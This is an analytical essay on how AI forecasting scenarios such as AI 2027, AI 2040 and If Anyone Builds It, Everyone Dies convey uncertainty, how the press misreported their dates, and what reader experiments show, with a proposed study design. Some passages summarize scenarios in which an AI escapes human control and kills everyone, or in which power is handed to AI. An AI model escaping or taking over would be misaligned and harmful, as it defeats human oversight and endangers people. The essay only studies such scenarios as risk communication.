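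Readers can easily attach these numbers to the wrong event. Hamamoto first reported the 42% as the plan's estimated chance of success and later corrected this. The figure assumes that the United States attempts the plan. Someone who gave such an attempt a 10% chance and agreed with Lifland about the rest would put the chance of both Plan A and a great future at about 4%. The full story must be less likely still, because it also specifies dates, a split of the world's computing power, and payments to every American adult starting at $45,000 a year.

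For Plan D, the authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover ranged from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). Listing each estimate separately was a good choice because an average would have hidden this disagreement. Lifland also wrote that he was "very much not confident" in his exact numbers, though he was confident that Plan A was much better than racing.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post suggesting further work, argues that most proposals are abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which makes their costs and contradictions hard to see. He wants people to write many competing detailed scenarios, including some for rival plans. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called testing plans this way "scenario scrutiny" and said many plans turn out not to work when someone spells out what carrying them out would involve.

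Trying to write a believable story in which a plan works is a reasonable way to find the plan's faults, but succeeding shows only that such a story can be written. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says openly that the story assumes America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they naturally would. He suggests using the plan as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals, which doesn't require anyone to think it will happen.

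### Corrections after publication

A published scenario stays the same when its authors' views change, so the *AI 2027* team has published new forecasts and graded its old ones. Hamamoto describes how Lifland and Kokotajlo checked *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, the team put the figure at about 70 to 90%.

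Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he thought AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. That date is later than the one in the first scenario and earlier than the 2030 date in the second, so neither scenario gives his current view.

### Several stories without a central one

Some organizations publish several scenarios rather than single out one future. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five in *Advanced AI possible futures* (2025). They range from a plateau in AI's abilities to a rapid takeoff driven by systems that improve themselves. The researchers built them by combining the main uncertain factors, such as the speed of progress and who holds power, in different ways. CFG says the scenarios show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, "rather than predicting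 a single outcome".

The online version also lists a scenario's assumptions before its story begins, and links to the evidence for and against such assumptions. One scenario assumes that private funding for huge new training facilities dries up because AI has not changed the economy as quickly as companies promised. Readers can decide whether they accept a premise before they become absorbed in what follows from it, whereas readers of *AI 2027* have to pick out many of its premises from the story or look for them in the supplements.

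*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, contains several scenarios and states that they are not predictions and that the real future may mix elements of all of them. A chart with six axes sums up each scenario, so readers can see at a glance that a future with very capable AI might also have weak security and little international cooperation.

The UK paper expresses more confidence about general trends. It predicts that AI's abilities will keep increasing and that by 2030 AI systems will "likely" work with more autonomy than they do now. It also notes that even in scenarios where progress slows sharply, people could benefit by finding new uses for existing systems. A conclusion that holds in very different scenarios doesn't depend on the details of any one story, but it could still be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption.

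Neither group offers its stories as forecasts with odds. That avoids false precision, but readers may treat all the stories as equally likely, much as people in the research on competing explanations gave each of five explanations about a fifth of the probability. A planner doesn't need odds to check whether a policy would work in all five futures, but she needs at least rough ones to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

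### A story whose authors are sure of the ending

Yudkowsky and Soares take almost the opposite approach in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle part of the book, "One Extinction Scenario", tells how an AI escapes human control and eventually kills everyone. They don't claim that events will follow this route. They argue that an ending can be much easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

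In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares separate the full story from its main outcome more sharply than the other scenario writers do. They give no probability for either, but they state as a fact that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Readers should judge that claim by the arguments in the rest of the book, because a hole in the story wouldn't refute it and a convincing story isn't much evidence for it.

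Writers can also show that a scenario is only an illustration by publishing a second one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* reuses OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the race in *AI 2027*, but gives it two rivals with their own advanced models, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. The two stories can't both happen as told, so a reader of both can see that the group isn't committed to every detail of either.

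None of these writers gives a probability for a full story. This is understandable, because the probability that dozens of dated events all happen as described would be close to zero, and readers might then dismiss the main outcome too. A few probabilities for the main outcome and the most important steps would be more useful, provided they appear beside the events they describe. If *AI 2027* had printed "10–20%" next to the passage about the AI systems' goals, readers would have seen the uncertainty and the detail together.

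## Did readers of AI scenarios notice the stated uncertainty?

Some readers noticed the stated uncertainty and others lost track of it, but nobody has counted how many did either. The evidence comes from news articles, essays, online comments and one fall in the stock market. It shows what happened to particular dates and probabilities when other people passed them on. It doesn't show what people would have believed without the writers' caveats, which only a randomized experiment could show.

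### How newspapers reported a change of date

Around the start of 2026, newspapers covered a new forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The expert was Kokotajlo. On January 27, his group published a correction, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which describes three mistakes in the coverage:

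- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the authors' old mode with the date the new model gives when every input has its median value.
- The same four treated the forecast that the model's website displayed by default as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's assumptions.

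Mixing up a mode and a median can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. The forecaster in the earlier example had a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. If a newspaper reports the mode one year and the median the next, its readers will think she has pushed her forecast back by three years.

The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. His median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. A reader who measured from the 2027 mode instead would have calculated a shift of about three and a half years. A reader who also confused him with Lifland, whose median was then January 2035, could have overstated the shift even more.

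AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It calls comparing modes with medians wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues had added their paragraph about modes and medians to the scenario's foreword in November 2025, before these articles appeared. A plain statement at the front of the scenario was therefore not enough to prevent the mistake, although reporters writing about a new model may never have gone back to the old scenario.

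These articles are also a biased sample. The authors picked them because they contained errors, and did not say how many other articles got the dates right.

### A forecast that moved away and came back

The table shows the date by which each of the two forecasters thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived. They define AGI here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

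| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row is approximate because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a shift of about a year and a half but gives no exact dates. Both forecasters had become more impressed by AI's progress at coding.

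The main forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) is for an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for it was November 2027, compared with late 2029 in his January forecast. Lifland's was January 2030, but that date alone doesn't show how uncertain he was. He gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. This puts 40% of the probability in the two and a half years before his median and the next 40% in the more than 40 years after it.

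The biggest change came in November 2026, after METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up AI development as much as it did in the scenario five months later. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary at an AI company, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. By the end of the year, a newspaper reader who remembered only the January headlines would have been wrong about their views.

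MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 essay giving one author's views, predicted that people would probably look back on the scenario as too fast. It explained that many surprises, such as a war or strict regulation, could slow AI down a lot, while few could speed it up as much, and that the scenario left most of these surprises out. The essay's author wished that *AI 2027* had made this warning more visible.

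The prediction came true within a year, but for a different reason. The January articles appeared after the authors changed their forecasts, not after a war or a new law. By November, the authors no longer thought the scenario's date was early.

Even this careful reader may have overstated the forecast. The essay opens by saying that *AI 2027* predicts "a strong chance" that all humans will be effectively dead in six years, but some of the scenario's authors had median dates for AGI that were later than that.

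### Does a story built on the mode mislead?

AI 2027's authors defend setting the story in 2027 as a fair best guess because it was the most likely year. But readers and authors have disagreed about what "most likely" meant. In a forum discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader recalled the authors repeatedly saying that the scenario was faster than their mode. One author replied that they had said it was faster than their *median*, and that it was close to most of their modes.

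Another reader objected that a story will usually be too fast if its writers build it by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next. Suppose a story has three stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking three. A writer who chooses the most likely length for each stage will write a story that lasts three years. The chance of that total is only 12.5%, while the most likely total, five years, has a 28.5% chance.

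This objection is sound for a date that comes from adding up stages. It applies less to the date in the title of *AI 2027*, which began as Kokotajlo's overall median, than to the intervals between events in the story, which the authors wrote one period at a time.

When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten suggested that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which may be the most useful description. It means there was about a one-in-five chance that things would move at least as fast. 2027 could still be the mode, but readers can infer from this description that events would probably be slower, which they can't infer from the word "mode".

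### What happened to the November forecast

The November update included a range of probabilities and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Its subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", left out both. The authors were calling for such a slowdown, but someone who saw only the subtitle could easily think they considered one impossible.

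Critics also left out the uncertainty in summarizing the forecast. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives this economist-style summary of a 35–65% chance: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027".

Tadepalli had just quoted the range correctly, so this was a shortcut rather than a misunderstanding. But an event with a 35% chance will probably not happen, and a reader who remembers only the short version will think the authors were much surer than they were.

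Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, noticed something similar among people who agreed with the update, and worried that some were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thought any good plan should work whether or not one arrived that year.

Other readers kept the details. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his position", 2026), included the condition about a slowdown and Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. It also reported that AI might be responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and explained that this was METR's guess and very uncertain.

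Readers who notice the numbers can still misread them. In September 2026, a commenter on a post by AI Futures Project (2026) noted that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was February 2033. The commenter then expected AGI to arrive between Christmas 2026 and February 2033. This treats the median as the latest likely date, but half of the probability lies after it.

### A scenario that may have moved the stock market

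On February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. The opening describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, AI agents replace large numbers of white-collar workers, who then spend less and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38%.

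Share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Investors had already sold shares in several waves over the previous year because of fears about AI, including cheaper competition from China and a possible bubble, so nobody can tell from the dip alone how much of it the essay caused.

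Even if the essay caused all of it, that wouldn't show investors had ignored the label. Suppose a share is worth $100 if there is no crisis and $62 if there is one. Investors who give the crisis a 2% chance should pay $99.24. If the essay persuades them that the chance is 5%, they should pay $98.10, which is about 1.1% less. They would still be 95% sure the crisis won't happen, which is consistent with reading the story as a scenario. Some traders may also have sold without changing their minds about AI, because they expected others to sell.

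How people wrote about the essay is better evidence. The Fortune article *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls it a "highly speculative piece of financial fiction". Lichtenberg clearly knew the story was hypothetical, but he still slipped into describing it as a forecast when he wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private lending.

In a rebuttal published by the trading firm Citadel Securities, Frank Flight joked that economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead, yet job destruction could apparently be "inferred with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". Citrini had not claimed that certainty, so the criticism applies more to readers who took the essay as a forecast.

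Flight's other arguments didn't depend on how sure Citrini was. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, although the essay described such jobs as already collapsing. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, and replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies were using. If that made computing more expensive than human labor for some tasks, companies would keep the humans. He also argued that higher productivity lowers prices and that people spend or reinvest the profits, so demand wouldn't collapse as it does in the essay.

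Labeling a scenario as not a prediction doesn't and shouldn't protect it from this kind of criticism, because it can still contain false claims about the present or rely on a mechanism that couldn't work. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who had mostly sided with the critics, then considered a milder possibility, in which profits grow while wages stagnate, as happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. A careful reader should likewise ask whether something like the main outcome could happen even if the full story doesn't.

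### Which parts of *AI 2040* do its authors want?

One critic of *AI 2040* noticed that its authors had labeled it a recommendation but couldn't tell what the label covered. The AI Futures Project had paid this critic to comment on drafts, then asked for the remaining objections in writing to accompany the launch.

The critic called the scenario an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. Its authors left out events they thought undesirable or too unlikely, so readers can't tell whether the authors want a particular event, don't care about it, or dislike it but think it unavoidable.

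The main example was the handover of power to AI systems in 2040. Experts in the story come to regard alignment as a science in 2038 and begin to trust AI systems in 2039, which leaves ordinary people very little time to understand or agree to the handover. The critic wanted a far slower handover and couldn't tell whether the authors also wanted this.

The critic had advised the authors to remove every date after the international agreement, because the pace after that would depend on things nobody can predict. With 2040 in the title, many people would hear only that the authors recommend handing power to AI by that year.

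One reader replied that the supplements and expandable sections probably answered many of these questions. If so, they help only people who open them. Another reader suggested that the authors estimate the probability of their plan, and expected it to be too low to take seriously. The authors had already published their estimates in one of those supplements.

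## What have experiments on readers of AI risk texts found?

Nobody appears to have published a randomized test of how *AI 2027*, or any other long AI scenario, changes its readers' beliefs. Nobody seems to have tested a premortem, step-by-step probabilities or a rival story on such readers either. Researchers have tested shorter texts about AI risk, from headlines to essays. Most of these made readers somewhat more worried, and some raised readers' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe. But worry, probability estimates and support for policies don't always change together, and few studies measured all three.

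### Concern about AI

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues tested whether a story about one victim worries people more than statistics do. They gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had a version about an individual victim and a version that gave the size of the problem in numbers.

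All the stories increased concern. The versions with an individual victim increased it more, but only by 0.06 points on the researchers' scale. Readers also found these versions more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. The most compelling story described the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in an imagined future rather than taken from a news report. Ward and colleagues didn't ask readers how likely the events were, so their results can't show whether vivid details also make a forecast seem more probable.

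Longer texts have had modest effects too. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, people were given whole essays about AI risk, and 70% said they finished everything. Their concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used excerpts from several articles in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. In one part of the experiment, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks and answered questions before and after. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on safety testing is less certain because the questions about it differed before and after. The results were inconclusive for readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to the main outcome of the four-step scenario.

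Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, with or without humanlike language, such as a reference to how models "think". The humanlike language made little or no difference to their views. This is weak evidence that giving an AI system a name and goals doesn't by itself make a scenario more alarming, because a character in a story humanizes an AI much more than a few phrases in an explanation do.

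In a May 2024 experiment, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits or its risks. Participants rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. The article about risks lowered these ratings by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The ratings don't measure how likely participants thought a catastrophe was, since someone can expect AI to harm schools without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

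### The probability of a catastrophe

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes a master's project at Oxford that measured likelihood and had a control group. The project randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to the control group or to one of three groups, each given a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about ways to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope.

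The frightening article most increased readers' estimates of how likely an existential catastrophe is, followed by the mixed one. The frightening article also raised the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. But readers found it less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear. Johanna warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

In the largest set of experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies. Participants saw five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as biased decisions, five about benefits, or none. Each item was only a headline and the short text below it.

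Items about existential risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the catastrophe, so some may have given higher ratings because they became convinced that AI *could* destroy humanity, while still thinking it very unlikely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity after their first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

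The experiments found no consistent sign that reading about existential risks made people less concerned about immediate harms, which they still considered more likely than existential ones. Readers of a dramatic scenario may therefore still worry about other dangers from AI. But the experiments didn't test whether a story about a stolen model makes readers overlook other ways developers could lose control.

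Two studies found larger changes in probability estimates but had no control group. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes surveys of 500 American and Dutch adults who read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. People asked the same question before and after a warning may guess that the researchers expect a higher number the second time.

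Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

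Most people (54) chose the same range as before, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The ranges were wide, so moving up from 40–60% to the next one counted as a rise of 20 percentage points. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, although an hour's discussion gives little reason for certainty about such a question.

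These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the results would exaggerate the talk's effect. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, so their answers were conditional probabilities. Someone who expected strict regulation could answer 60% and still think the overall risk was much lower.

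### Counterarguments and answer formats

The closest thing to a test of a debiasing aid is a set of four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

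In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. The main poll, which had 500 participants, left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The counterarguments probably caused the difference, but AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see them. The result fits O'Keefe's finding that mentioning objections without answering them tends to make a message less persuasive, but it doesn't show that readers became more accurate. If a text pairs each argument for a risk with several unanswered objections, readers may lower their estimates even if the objections are weak.

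The answers were also hard to interpret. Participants rated a control argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which is no reason to expect extinction. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%.

The way people entered their answers also affected the numbers. Estimates were much lower when people chose a range by clicking a button than when they typed a number or used a slider. Two of the buttons covered ranges below 5%, which may have made a low answer seem more acceptable. With a slider, more people changed their answers, some up and some down, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

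In a 2023 survey on existential risks, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". The example answers also differed, so either the examples or the format could have caused the gap. A frequency format might therefore change the size of readers' estimates as well as help them see that the detailed story is only one way the main outcome could happen.

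### Earlier dates and support for policies

Giving a forecast an earlier date may affect readers less than writers expect. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, and each group was given a different date for the change (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no date.

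Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, reading a forecast increased concern about unemployment but didn't change support for policies. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, possibly because readers found it more believable. However, the difference between the effects of the 2060 and 2026 forecasts could be due to chance.

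The year in a scenario's title may therefore have little effect on how worried its readers are, even if newspapers emphasize it. But Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, and readers might react differently to a date for losing control of AI.

In Johanna's experiment, all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though its lead over the other two could be due to chance. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation was more likely to work, which may explain why they supported it despite seeing less risk. Researchers who measured only support for the agency could wrongly conclude that the hopeful article had made a catastrophe seem most likely.

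### What an hour of reading might do

These studies suggest that an hour-long scenario would make many newcomers more worried and might raise their estimates of the main outcome by a few percentage points. They give no reason to expect an effect many times larger than a short text's. The Harvard event, which lasted about an hour, raised the average estimate by 6.4 points, and the articles and videos in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys raised it by 6.8, but the audiences and questions were too different for a fair comparison of length.

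People who already know the subject will probably change their minds less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

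Fewer readers may also be new to AI risk now than when researchers ran many of these experiments. In a survey of 300 people for Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 24% named AI, without prompting, as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction. The group's figure in early 2023 was 7%.

None of these studies measured the probability readers gave to a full story with several steps, so they can't show whether readers of a long scenario break the conjunction rule, or how much a convincing plot raises their estimate of the full story. They also provide little evidence of how long any change lasts, because readers answered the final surveys in the same session as the reading.

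### The missing experiment

An experiment could fill this gap by expanding the four-step AI scenario into a text that takes an hour to read. Researchers would randomly assign people to six groups:

- One group reads an unrelated text of the same length.
- One reads the scenario alone.
- One reads it with a conditional probability beside each step.
- One reads it with counts of imagined futures, such as 30 in 1,000 for the full story and 110 in 1,000 for the main outcome.
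- One reads it and then does a premortem on the main outcome.
- One reads it and then a rival story in which nobody steals the model.

The premortem and the rival story take extra time, so the other groups would need a neutral task of the same length, such as writing a summary.

Everyone would then estimate the probability of the full story and of the main outcome. The group that read the unrelated text would first need a short description of the four steps. Seeing both questions together can help people notice the conjunction rule, so half of each group should estimate the full story first and the other half the main outcome first, and nobody should be able to go back. Their first answers would show what they thought before comparing the two. Researchers should also vary whether people answer in percentages or as a number out of 1,000, since the format could change the estimates in every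 group.

Asking about both outcomes matters because an aid can correct one estimate and distort the other. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What people read | Full story | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 5% | 12% |
| Scenario alone | 20% | 15% |
| Scenario with aid X | 5% | 14% |
| Scenario with aid Y | 5% | 4% |

Both aids reduce readers' estimates for the full story by the same amount. Readers given aid X still take the main outcome about as seriously as before, while readers given aid Y dismiss the danger along with the story, and their average answers still break the conjunction rule. Researchers who asked only about the full story would think the two aids worked equally well.

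Step probabilities might have the same fault as aid Y. They multiply to 3% for the full story, and a reader could easily mistake that for the probability of the main outcome. Readers might also just repeat the author's numbers. Researchers could check for this by giving some readers a version with higher probabilities and seeing whether those readers gave higher answers.

The experiment would need about 4,800 people, enough for about 400 first answers per group to each question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. This assumes that estimates within a group typically differ from the average by about 25 percentage points. Detecting a difference as small as the 1.3-point change in the AI Impacts poll would take about 15 times as many people.

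The researchers would ask the same questions again about six weeks later, without letting people reread the text. If a third of the participants didn't return, the experiment would have to start with 7,200 people. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for an expected hour of work. At that rate, the first session would cost about $119,000 before fees. Some extra participants should answer only at the later date, because people who gave a number earlier may remember and repeat it.

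Dropouts could also bias the results. Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 3% of those who read the Doomsday packet but 19% of those who read one of the explanations of language models. If a tedious table of probabilities made impatient readers give up, the people left in that group would be unusually careful. The researchers should therefore try to get estimates from everyone assigned to a group, including people who stopped reading.

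To measure accuracy as well, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with dozens of scenarios about the next few months, such as new laws or product launches, and score readers' estimates once the outcomes were known. They could then tell whether an aid had made readers more accurate or only more doubtful, though an aid that improved accuracy on these scenarios might still fail on a longer and stranger one.
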